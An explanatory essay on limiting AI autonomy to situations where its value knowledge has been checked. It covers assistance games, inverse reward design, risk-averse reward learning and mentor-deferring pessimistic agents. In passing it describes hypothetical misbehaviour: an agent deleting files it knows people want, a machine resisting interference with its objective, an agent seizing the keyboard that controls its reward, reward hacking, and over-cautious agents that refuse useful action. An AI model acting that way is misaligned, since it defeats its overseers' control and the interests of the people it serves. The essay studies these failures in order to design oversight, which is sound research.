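# Limiting an AI's actions to areas where its knowledge of human values has been checked

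## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI systems now delete files, send messages, buy things and drive cars as well as answer questions. Whoever deploys one has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. Developers can base that decision on skill, by measuring how often the system finishes a task correctly, and on danger, by estimating how much damage it could do. A proposed deployment rule adds another basis, the system's knowledge of what people want. Under this rule, an AI acts on its own only in areas where someone has measured that knowledge and found it sufficient. Everywhere else it asks a person, declines to act or takes a safe default, such as leaving things as they are.

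*Value knowledge* is what an AI knows about which outcomes and actions the people it serves would approve of. *Value coverage* is the share of situations the AI may face where tests have shown that this knowledge is good enough for the stakes. The *scope of action* is the set of tasks, tools, places and conditions in which the AI may act without asking. The rule limits the scope of action to the covered situations. Outside them, the AI either abstains (declines to act) or defers (passes the decision to a human).

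### Competence, value knowledge and motivation

An agent (an AI program that carries out tasks) might be given the job of tidying an office team's shared folder. Someone deciding whether to let it work unsupervised could test its competence, such as whether it can find duplicates and move a file without corrupting it. They could test its value knowledge, such as whether it knows that the team would miss an old supplier contract but not forty near-identical drafts. They could also test its motivation, meaning whether it acts on what it knows when it has an incentive to do otherwise, such as a score for freeing disk space.

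An AI can know what people value without having the competence or motivation to act on it. An agent trained to free space may correctly predict that the team wants the contract and delete it anyway. If a test ends with the contract deleted, the agent might have misread the file, not known that contracts matter, or known this without it affecting its choice. Asking the agent which files the team would want to keep tests its knowledge separately, but reveals little about what it will do. Value coverage is therefore at best a necessary condition for letting an AI act alone, and competence and motivation need separate evidence.

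Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants for its Claude models, similarly distinguishes "genuine care and ethical motivation" from the practical wisdom to apply them, and asks for both. But Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and wants Claude to find the best action in situations that rules fail to anticipate. The coverage rule takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring an AI to stop and ask when such a situation is untested. When it published the document, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals", so writing values down does not show that a model has learned them.

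The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to the comparison with trusted professionals that this approach invites. Senior professionals get discretion partly because someone can sue them, dismiss them or take away their licence, and nothing of the kind applies to Claude. Checking Claude's knowledge of human values would be something like the exam a professional passes before getting a licence, but it would not make Claude liable in any of these ways.

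### The shared folder in numbers

Research on this subject takes much of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or outcome, and researchers use it to represent what a person wants. A *policy* is a way of choosing an action in each situation. Designers who do not know the right reward function can give the agent several candidates and a probability for each. *Value learning*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, credits an early version of this idea to Daniel Dewey, whose agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions and reweighs them as it interacts with the world. It scores an action by the average over the pool:

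expected value of an action = sum over candidates of (probability of the candidate × value of the action under that candidate)

The folder example needs only two candidates. Under the first, the team wants a certain file deleted, and under the second, it wants the file kept. The agent gives the first a probability of 98%. Asking carries a penalty of 1 for the interruption. A correct deletion carries no penalty, and a wrong one carries a penalty of 10 if the team can recover the file and 1,000 if it cannot.

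Deleting a recoverable file has an expected loss of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking, so the agent should delete it. For an unrecoverable file, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the agent should ask. In general, if *p* is the agent's confidence, *c* the loss from asking and *L* the loss from a mistake, acting is better when (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*. The agent therefore needs confidence above 90% to delete the recoverable file and above 99.9% to delete the unrecoverable one.

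A *pessimistic policy* is more cautious. It judges each action by the hypothesis under which that action turns out worst, among those the agent still considers plausible. If a 2% probability counts as plausible, the agent considers only the possibility that the team wants the file. It compares a loss of 10 or 1,000 with a loss of 1 for asking, so it asks in both cases.

### Why the agent's own confidence cannot set the limit

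All of this arithmetic depends on the 98% figure. If nobody has checked that figure on files of this kind, the agent can't rely on the result, even if it calculates correctly.

The figure can mislead even when it is a correct average. Suppose the agent has judged 950 temporary files and 50 scanned contracts. It judged all the temporary files correctly, but only 30 of the contracts. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but its accuracy on contracts is 60%. Deleting a contract therefore has an expected loss of 4 if the contract is recoverable and 400 if it is not, so the agent should have asked. Moving from a folder full of temporary files to one full of contracts is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which people train or test a system and those in which they use it.

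Telling the agent to be more doubtful helps only if it can tell where it is likely to be wrong. It learns to estimate its own reliability from the same training that teaches it what the team wants, so a gap in its experience can make it wrong about both. This is the argument for having someone else set the boundary. A tester samples each kind of file, compares the agent's verdicts with the owners', and lets the agent act only on the kinds it judges well enough. Within that boundary, the agent can still use its own confidence to decide when to ask.

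The stakes determine how much checking this takes. If the agent makes no mistakes on 29 randomly chosen files of one kind, the tester can rule out an error rate above 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is roughly the standard for recoverable files. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 files without a mistake, and few teams will review 3,000 contracts before letting a program tidy them. They would do better to keep deleted files for a month, so that mistaken deletions can be undone and the agent needs less checking.

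A boundary set from outside the agent can also fail, because the tester chooses the categories and may group routine supplier contracts with the papers of a pending lawsuit. Distribution shift can then make the test results unreliable as well as the agent's behavior, since a test on supplier contracts may not show how the agent would handle the lawsuit papers.

### Machines that know they are uncertain

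Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the best-known case for building doubt about human preferences into AI from the start. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he criticises what he calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and a machine pursues it. He argues that people can seldom specify objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will resist interference with it. He proposes that the machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should begin uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. In the simplest formal version, which he calls an assistance game, a human knows the reward function but a robot does not. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates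 it as the two interact.

Russell explains why asking is useful. If an agent could never learn more about what people want, it might as well replace its uncertainty with the average reward function and maximise that. When more evidence is available, this replacement is a mistake, because the agent gives up the chance to learn what people want before acting.

The same reasoning gives a robot grounds to accept being switched off. Let *U* be the true worth of an action to the human, with doing nothing worth zero. If the robot acts at once, it can expect the average of *U*. If it leaves the decision to a human who knows *U*, it can expect the average of max(*U*, 0), because the human will stop the action whenever *U* is negative. This is never below the average of *U* or below zero, so the robot can expect deferring to be at least as good as acting at once or doing nothing. The advantage shrinks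 when the human makes mistakes or when asking has a downside, as it does in the folder example.

This does little to remove the need for outside measurement, because the results depend on the robot's starting distribution. Russell says that the proof that such a robot has non-negative value to humans requires assumptions about that distribution. If none of the agent's candidate reward functions gives any value to a contract that nobody has opened for ten years, the agent will be certain that it can discard the contract and will have no reason to ask first.

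Roger Dearnaley, an alignment researcher and former AI engineer, comes closer to the coverage rule in a forum post, *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*. He considers a future AI that can do scientific research and that learns human preferences while acting on them. He points out that any competent scientist knows models are valid only within a limited region. To predict which atomic nuclei are stable, for example, physicists use a coarser model that works at that scale instead of calculating from the fundamental theory of particles. Dearnaley applies this to models of human preferences as well, so the AI should take only actions whose outcomes stay within the region where both its physical models and its models of human utility hold. The AI knows least about how people would feel in states far from anything they have experienced.

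Dearnaley distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that an estimate of 2% could represent. Sometimes an agent knows the odds and can reasonably act on them, as when long experience with one kind of file shows that the team wants to keep one in fifty. At other times it does not know which model applies, and the 2% is little more than a guess. He recommends pessimism in the second case, arguing that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an ill-informed change will usually make things worse. He also warns of the "optimizer's curse". An agent that compares thousands of ways to reorganise a folder and picks the one with the highest estimated approval will tend to choose a plan whose score is high partly because of error.

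Dearnaley expects such an AI to research human preferences, because better knowledge would widen the region in which it could act. Progress might then have to wait for what he calls "customer surveys on humans". But his AI stays inside what it *believes* to be the valid region, and he grants that the region's borders remain somewhat uncertain even for very well-tested models. He also doubts that a neural network trained by current methods alone could keep track of those borders. Both points strengthen the case for having someone other than the AI check where the borders lie.

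Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with three posts in the AI Alignment Forum's *Conservatism (AI)* collection, starts from the idea that a good human assistant who is confused, or torn between considerations, will stop and ask, or do only what is clearly fine in every respect. Byrnes thinks developers could build detectors for both states in an AI with a brain-like design. Confusion would show up as two well-supported models making contradictory predictions, and conflict as a plan with one very attractive part and one very unattractive part. The system could then rate a plan by its least attractive part instead of by the average, so that any misgiving could rule the plan out.

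He admits that somebody must set the thresholds, because an AI with too many vetoes does nothing and one with too few misses things that matter. Doing nothing is also a poor default for a system in charge of a car or a power grid, so he would have people keep the AI out of such jobs at first. The larger problem for the coverage rule is that an AI can make mistakes confidently. For example, an agent that has never learned why old contracts matter will show no confusion or conflict when it deletes one.

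### Values that an AI may be unable to learn

The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that the problem is uncertainty about human values. Chang (2021) argues in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* that even complete knowledge of those values might not fit into a reward function. Some values share no common scale. Some options, such as two very different careers, are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. People also create some of their values by committing to a choice, so watching their earlier behaviour, as Russell proposes, will not reveal those values. Chang preferred to develop a new kind of AI that respects these features of human values. Failing that, she wrote, AI should remain a calculating aid of limited use and make none of our decisions.

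Chang has since moved away from that fallback. In *Human in the Loop!*, a later book chapter, she calls the attempt to restrict AI to being a mere aid "unfortunate", because no government could enforce it worldwide and because algorithms already choose people's news and decide on their mortgages. She now wants machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person when they meet one. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reports the same view.

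Stephen Downes, a writer on learning technology, replied to the 2021 article that deep learning systems do weigh many possibilities, and asked which human values Chang meant. His point about weighing does little to challenge the idea of parity, since a system can weigh many considerations and still end with a ranking. His question about values is harder to dismiss, because testers have to measure value coverage against somebody's approval, and the members of a team that shares a folder may disagree.

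If Chang is right about parity, accuracy is the wrong test for some decisions. Suppose a team could arrange its archive by client or by year, and the two options are on a par. Then there is no correct answer for the agent to be 98% sure of, and more data will not produce one. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* concludes that whether to delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the size of the stakes. That goes too far as a general policy, because the stakes are what separate the two deletions in the folder. But it does suggest that a map of value coverage should mark some choices to hand back to people, however well the agent predicts what they would say.

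### How much value knowledge safe help requires

One objection is that the rule is stricter than safety requires. Byrnes contrasts two possible instructions for a personal assistant. The first is to help as much as possible while making very sure to avoid anything the employer would consider catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. The second is to work out the employer's complete preferences and pursue them to the limit in every conceivable situation. A sensible person could probably follow the first instruction, even for an employer from an unfamiliar culture, by watching, asking a lot of questions and accepting being unhelpful now and then. They would probably make some embarrassing mistakes but no disastrous ones. On this view, an AI needs a good understanding of what people widely regard as acceptable, but not of the rest of their values.

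For ordinary tasks this seems right, and it makes the rule easier to apply. A tester only has to establish that the tidying agent recognises which losses its team would not accept and when it should ask, not that it understands everything the team cares about.

Problems arise when the task is out of the ordinary. What counts as a large or harmful effect depends on what people value. Compressing ten thousand log files changes a great deal but bothers nobody, while removing one signed page can make a company lose a lawsuit. The AI also needs to know what people value to judge when to ask, because most possible questions waste the team's time and a few are vital. A very capable system may also reach a familiar result by a method no human assistant would have thought of, and an observer would see nothing odd in the result.

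Caution also depends on having a safe default action. The tidying agent can always leave a file where it is. An AI advising a government on which of two untried technologies to permit has no safe default, because choosing either one, or delaying, leads to conditions that nobody has lived in. It can refer the question to people, but it still has to decide which consequences to describe to them, and they may not know what they would want either.

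## A robot that avoids terrain its designer never considered

In the folder example, somebody had already listed the reward functions that the team might have in mind. With inverse reward design, a robot works out such a list itself, with probabilities, from the one reward function its designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Inverse Reward Design* with the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight into it.

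### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environments she had in mind. Her reward produced good driving on maps of grass and dirt. A reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same driving on those maps, so the robot can't infer anything about her preferences on lava from the missing penalty.

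In the mathematical version, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let *w* be the true weights and *v* the weights Alice wrote. Let *f*(*v*) be the average feature totals of the routes the robot would take on the training map if it followed *v*. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true standards:

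P(*v* | *w*) = exp(β × *w*·*f*(*v*)) / Z(*w*)

Here *w*·*f*(*v*) is the true value of the resulting behaviour, and β expresses how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. Z(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, meaning the probability of each set of true weights once the robot has seen the written ones:

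P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × *w*·*f*(*v*)) / Z(*w*)

The prior P(*w*) is whatever the robot assumed beforehand.

Suppose β is 1 and Alice could have written only two rewards, one that keeps the robot off the grass and one that sends it across two grass cells. She wrote the first. If grass is really worth −1 a cell to her, the model gives that choice a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. If grass is worth +1, the probability is 12%. A robot that started with even odds is now 88% sure that Alice dislikes grass.

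The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation, because the training map contains none. The lava total in *f* is zero whichever reward the designer writes, so the formula always multiplies the lava weight by zero. The weight cancels out, and the robot's belief about it stays at its prior.

Calculating Z(*w*) exactly would mean planning routes for every reward Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it. They either sampled some of those rewards or treated the written reward as if it were a small set of demonstrated routes.

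### Planning for the worst sample

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 0.1, a five-step route crosses two lava cells, and a nine-step route avoids them. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −1, 0 and +1.

| Lava weight | Five steps, two lava cells | Nine steps, no lava |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.5 | −0.9 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
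| +1 | +1.5 | −0.9 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Worst | −2.5 | −0.9 |

A robot that maximises the average score crosses the lava, just as it would if it were sure that lava was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a pessimistic planner, which samples sets of weights from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case score across them. In the example, it takes the detour.

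For this to work, the rewards need a common reference point, because a reward has no natural zero. Suppose the robot counts lava cells relative to the short route, so that the short route scores zero on lava and the long route scores minus two. The routes themselves haven't changed, and their average rewards are still −0.5 and −0.9. But the long route's worst case is now −2.9, which occurs if lava is worth +1, while the short route's is −0.5, so the cautious planner takes the short route through the lava.

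The remedy is to subtract from each route's reward the value that the same weights give to a fixed reference. If the reference is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features of the training behaviour, so that ordinary driving counts as zero. They suspected that this worked because their test maps resembled the training map, and expected the right choice to vary with the situation. They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust, because the sample then needs only to include a set of weights in which lava is bad, rather than one in which every unfamiliar terrain is bad at once.

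The result also depends on how bad the robot's prior allows lava to be. If the lowest weight it includes is −1, the short route can't score below −2.5, so even the cautious robot would cross the lava if the detour took more than 25 steps. The training map can't provide a better limit, so whoever sets the prior has to allow for the possibility that unfamiliar ground will destroy the robot.

### The Lavaland tests

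Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the cells in the test maps were lava. They measured how often a robot using their method entered lava, and compared it with a robot that followed the written reward literally.

In the simpler tests, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the written reward left out the lava feature. In a variant, it had two sensors that agreed on every training cell but disagreed about lava. One read lava as grass, and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could mistake the lava for the target. The cautious robot treated a reward based on either sensor as equally likely, so it went to the target on which both sensors agreed. The method avoided lava reliably in these tests.

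A harder version removed the terrain labels. Instead, the robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the designer had samples of only dirt, grass and target. When the researchers fitted the written reward directly to these numbers, the method did about as well as before. Many sets of weights fitted the good driving in training but gave different rewards to cells with lava's pattern of numbers. The robot avoided those cells because it planned for the worst of these rewards.

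They also tried training a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and basing the reward on the labels. All the robots then did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell on a map as the target.

No human designer took part in the tests. In the simpler ones, a program picked the written reward at random. The model also treats a designer's mistakes as independent, but a real designer might make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

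### Learning from a driver instead of a written reward

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a more realistic robot in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. Their robot had no written reward and learned from a person who steered it, almost entirely on asphalt, through a part of a simulated village that had no mud. It then considered 64 possible reward functions, one for each way of giving grass, mud and asphalt a whole-number weight from −2 to 1.

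A standard method of learning rewards from demonstrations left mud at its starting weight of zero and gave grass a negative weight, so the robot preferred mud to grass. On three test courses, it spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its route in mud. With the new method and no prior preference between terrains, it spent 21% of the first route in mud and none of the other two. A prior that ranked the terrains reduced the share on the first course to 6%. Avoiding mud made the route on the second course more than 60% longer, but on the third course the new method without the ranking produced a slightly shorter route than the standard method.

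Caution may not have produced these results. The robot was supposed to give a terrain the lowest possible weight if its uncertainty about that terrain reached 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the ranking, mud scored 0.981 and grass 0.974, so the rule never applied and the robot used average weights. The average for mud was negative, probably in part because the permitted weights extended further below zero than above it. Ellis and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.95 would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2. The robot would then have treated a terrain its driver had visibly avoided and one the driver had never seen as equally bad, so the result depends heavily on the threshold.

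### Questions that reduce the uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots to eventually use the posterior to decide what to ask their designers. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice programs an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Among the training flights, a reward based on price and stops is enough to pick her favourite, a $7 nonstop daytime flight. She doesn't notice that she has left overnight flights out of the reward, and the assistant later buys one.

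The assistant's training examples may include overnight flights without showing what Alice thinks of them, because the flights did not affect which choice was best. Good *data coverage*, meaning that the training examples represent what a system will meet, therefore does not guarantee value coverage.

The assistant can find out how much Alice dislikes flying overnight by asking her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight, even if neither flight is her favourite. To choose a question, the assistant estimates the uncertainty about her answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward. This removes questions that she would answer almost at random. With simulated users, Mindermann and colleagues often recovered the true reward completely, but they acknowledged that their method could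 not learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) suggests a way around this. The system proposes new environments to the designer, choosing those in which her next reward function would be most informative. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) instead takes the environments from the robot's actual use. The robot stores the environments it encounters, and a person answers questions about each batch. The robot plans cautiously until the answers narrow the posterior. When Liampas introduced new features batch by batch on a 12 × 12 grid, the robot reached optimal performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start.

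Each update needed an answer, so a program that knew the true reward had to give about 40 answers for a very small world. A person would have to compare reward functions without knowing the true one, which Liampas expects to be very difficult unless they can see pictures of the routes each function produces.

Later researchers have tried to make the questions fewer or easier. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for behaviour that is probably close to optimal, rather than full knowledge of the reward. Once the robot knows that one action is worse than another, it doesn't need to ask how much worse. This suits the coverage rule, which requires only enough knowledge to act well.

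In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) do without the posterior, partly because people find it hard to supply a prior over reward functions. They train an agent on the written reward, ask how its routes compare with those of an existing policy, and learn a correction from the answers. This took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although the answers again came from a simulated person. The method finds mistakes by letting the agent make them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a real robot near lava.

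### New things that do not look new

All of these methods need unfamiliar things to show up as unfamiliar in the robot's features. The Lavaland classifier failed to meet this condition when it labelled lava as the target. Ellis and colleagues met it by taking perfect terrain labels from the simulator, including one for mud. Liampas's "new" features were in the robot's feature list from the start, set to zero until the batch in which they appeared. None of these experiments tests what happens when the robot has no way to represent the thing that matters.

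Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) address the same problem in a more general setting in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They start from an existing way of acting, the reference policy, and assume that the written reward correlates to some degree with the true reward in the situations that policy visits. They then train the agent for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. The assumption doesn't constrain the true reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the agent should avoid those situations because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

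The agent relies on a neural network to estimate which situations are unfamiliar so that it can avoid them. In some tests the agents still strayed into such situations, though less often when the researchers trained the network for longer. In two of the environments, a simulated pandemic and blood-sugar control, the network found no unfamiliar situations. Liu and colleagues say it may have missed rare ones. Their main scores exclude runs in which the agent strayed, and they report the time spent in unfamiliar situations separately. Their worst-case results are better than those of the earlier method they build on, but provide little evidence about what happens once an agent is in unfamiliar terrain such as lava.

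Two places can differ in value to Alice but have the same features. A lawn seeded yesterday may look like any other grass to the robot's sensors. Alice's reward was informative about grass, so the robot's posterior on grass is narrow, and it will cross the lawn whenever the shortcut is worth it. In inverse reward design, the designer's training environments and the robot's features together determine which terrain the robot avoids. Unlike in the folder example, no outside tester compares the result with Alice's opinion of particular places.

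### What caution gives up

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of "a giant pot of gold". Liampas describes planners that stayed near the start instead of going to their goal because the reward there was certain, a problem known as "blindness to success". He adds that a planner with a large enough penalty on uncertainty might choose an action known to be harmful over a useful one whose value is uncertain. Worst-case planning partly avoids this problem because it counts a known harm in full.

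Researchers still use the basic idea. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a grid with one tile of unknown reward. The human demonstration is consistent with either crossing the tile or going around it. When the agent plans with the average reward, it values crossing at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the average reward, the value of crossing falls to 2.7, so the agent goes around.

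In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on a full-sized off-road vehicle. The vehicle learned from about four hours of expert driving and estimated a range of possible penalties for driving over each patch of ground. On a snowy 1.4-kilometre course, it met traffic cones, which were not in its training data. When it planned with average penalties, it underestimated the penalty for the cones and had two collisions on the course. When it gave more weight to the worst part of each range, it drove around the cones and had no collisions, but its average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 metres per second.

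That is a small drawback, but two collisions on one course are also little evidence. To keep the vehicle from getting stuck, Triest and colleagues made it accept more risk when moving slowly. This is sensible in tall grass, but it also means that a vehicle that has slowed to a crawl in front of something unfamiliar will gradually become more likely to drive over it.

Another approach is to minimise regret, the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to pick the situations in which an agent trains. It shows that training on the situations with the lowest achievable reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal, because some situations go badly whatever the agent does. Regret avoids this problem because it measures how much better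 the agent could have done. But the method assumes a reliable reward in rare situations, which Alice failed to provide.

If the robot in the lava example minimised its greatest possible regret over the three lava weights, it would take the short route across the lava. That route's greatest regret is 1.6, when lava is worth −1, while the detour's is 2.4, when lava is worth +1. Regret counts a missed gain as heavily as a loss of the same size. If the lowest plausible lava weight is −10 instead of −1, the short route's greatest regret rises to 19.6 and the robot takes the detour. So a robot that minimises regret will be cautious only if its prior allows the possible harm from unfamiliar things to be much larger than the possible benefit. One reason to choose such a prior is Dearnaley's argument that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

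### Giving the robot a better guess

A robot can also start with some knowledge of lava. *Language as Cost* (2025) uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text, to identify hazards in a scene and raise the penalty for going near them before the robot has encountered any. In *OWLS*, by Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026), a person describes passable terrain in words, and a vision-language model scores every pixel of a camera image against the description. It can score terrain that isn't on any fixed list of labels. The researchers tested the system on a physical rover and on simulated Moon and Mars rovers.

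With such a model, Alice's robot might avoid lava even though she forgot it, because many other people have written about lava. In inverse reward design terms, the model replaces an arbitrary prior with an informed one. But the robot may not detect the limits of the model's knowledge. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot that interprets signs and recognises hazards without a hand-written rule for each. The paper acknowledges that the quality of these judgments depends on the underlying model and on the software that locates things in the image. If the model confidently scores dangerous ground as safe, a planner that is cautious only when uncertain may send the robot across it.

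## An agent that hands unfamiliar decisions to a human mentor

Alice's robot avoided unfamiliar ground but had nobody to ask about it along the way. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust. This agent is uncertain about how its surroundings work as well as about its reward function, and it may never meet the same situation twice.

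The agent starts with a list of *world-models*. Each one takes everything that has happened so far and a possible next action, and gives probabilities for the agent's next observation and its next reward, which is between 0 and 1. The list can be infinite, but it must include the true model. The agent assigns each model a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.

### How the agent chooses and when it asks

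To choose a plan, the agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. Like the cautious planner in Lavaland, it then scores each plan by its lowest value under any of those models, and picks the plan with the highest score. A plan's value is an average of the rewards it would bring, with earlier rewards counting for more.

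Suppose the agent that tidies the team's folder can either carry on as usual or try a new method, which rewrites every file in another format. It has three world-models:

| World-model | Probability | Value of usual method | Value of new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 26% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 4% | 0.5 | 0 |

If β is 0.95, the agent keeps A and B, which together have a probability of 96%. The new method is worth at least 0.7 under both, so the agent tries it. If β is 0.97, the agent must also keep C, in which rewriting the files permanently ends all reward. The new method's worst case is now 0, so the agent carries on as usual.

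Before each action, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor, who then chooses the action. It has a separate set of models of how the mentor chooses actions, and it updates their probabilities whenever the mentor acts. It picks one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much the mentor's way of acting would be worth in that world. The agent defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. For example, if the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's value is 0.8, and the random amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 15% probability.

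The rule leads the agent to ask the mentor more often in unfamiliar situations, even though it does not mention them. When plausible world-models predict different outcomes, the agent's worst case gets worse, while its estimate of the mentor's performance may stay the same.

### Matching the mentor without breaking precedent

Let V(π) be the value of following policy π in the true environment from the present moment on. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1,

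lim inf (as t → ∞) of [V(agent's own policy) − V(mentor's policy)] ≥ 0

In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

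The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. It covers any event *E* that a program could recognise within set limits on time and memory, although nobody has to write the program. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen, who posts as michaelcohen (2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The result is:

P(the agent is never the first to cause *E*) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

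Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world-model, and *c* is a positive constant that depends on *E*.

To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine a copy of the true world-model that matches it until *E* happens and predicts zero reward afterwards. No evidence can favour one model over the other before *E* happens, so the copy stays *c* times as probable as the original. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy on its list, and any plan that would cause *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a plan that avoids *E*, or defers to the mentor if every plan's worst case is zero.

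The necessary β can be extremely high. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. With a β of 0.95, the right-hand side is negative, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter note that it would help to have the mentor make every decision for a long initial period, because this would raise the probability of the true model before the agent starts to act.

### Precedent in place of approval

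This guarantee requires no knowledge of what people value. The agent treats everything unprecedented as suspect, so its designers don't need to list every possible catastrophe. But precedent is a rough substitute for approval. Once the mentor has deleted one worthless contract, deleting contracts has a precedent, and the agent may go on to delete a valuable one. The guarantee still covers narrower events, such as deleting a contract with a current supplier. However, these generally take a longer program to describe, and Cohen notes that more complex events need a higher β.

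Pessimism can also help an agent that is unsure what its reward depends on. In an example from michaelcohen's post, the reward might depend on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed the second explanation would have a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both explanations plausible would leave it alone, because seizing it would dissatisfy the operators. Cohen expects this to work at a much lower β than the formal guarantee against catastrophe needs.

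He doubted, however, that the agent would be useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for an AI alignment newsletter, noted that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. In theory the questions must eventually die out for any β below 1, but Cohen and Hutter could not show how long this takes. The calculations are also too large for anyone to run the agent as described, except with a very simple set of world-models.

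### A simpler agent and the number of questions it asks

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replaced the worst-case calculation with a simpler method. The true rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that it will one day receive a huge penalty, −*M*. Once it is getting good rewards consistently, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It maximises its ordinary expected reward, and defers to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or lower. If *M* is 999, a 0.2% chance of a permanent penalty from its best option is enough to make it defer, since 0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−999) = −1.

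The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn about good strategies it would not have tried. It can have several mentors, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually matches or outdoes the best of them at almost every step. They also show how fast this happens, which the earlier paper could not. Their safety result also partly solves the problem of the single worthless contract, because if *M* is large enough, the agent leaves the first several occurrences of an event to its mentors instead of only the first.

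However, the mentors have a lot of work to do. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen use for their proof, the agent becomes less likely to hand over control as time passes, but each period under a mentor gets longer. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. A practical version might need less mentoring, but nobody has proved that it would be as good.

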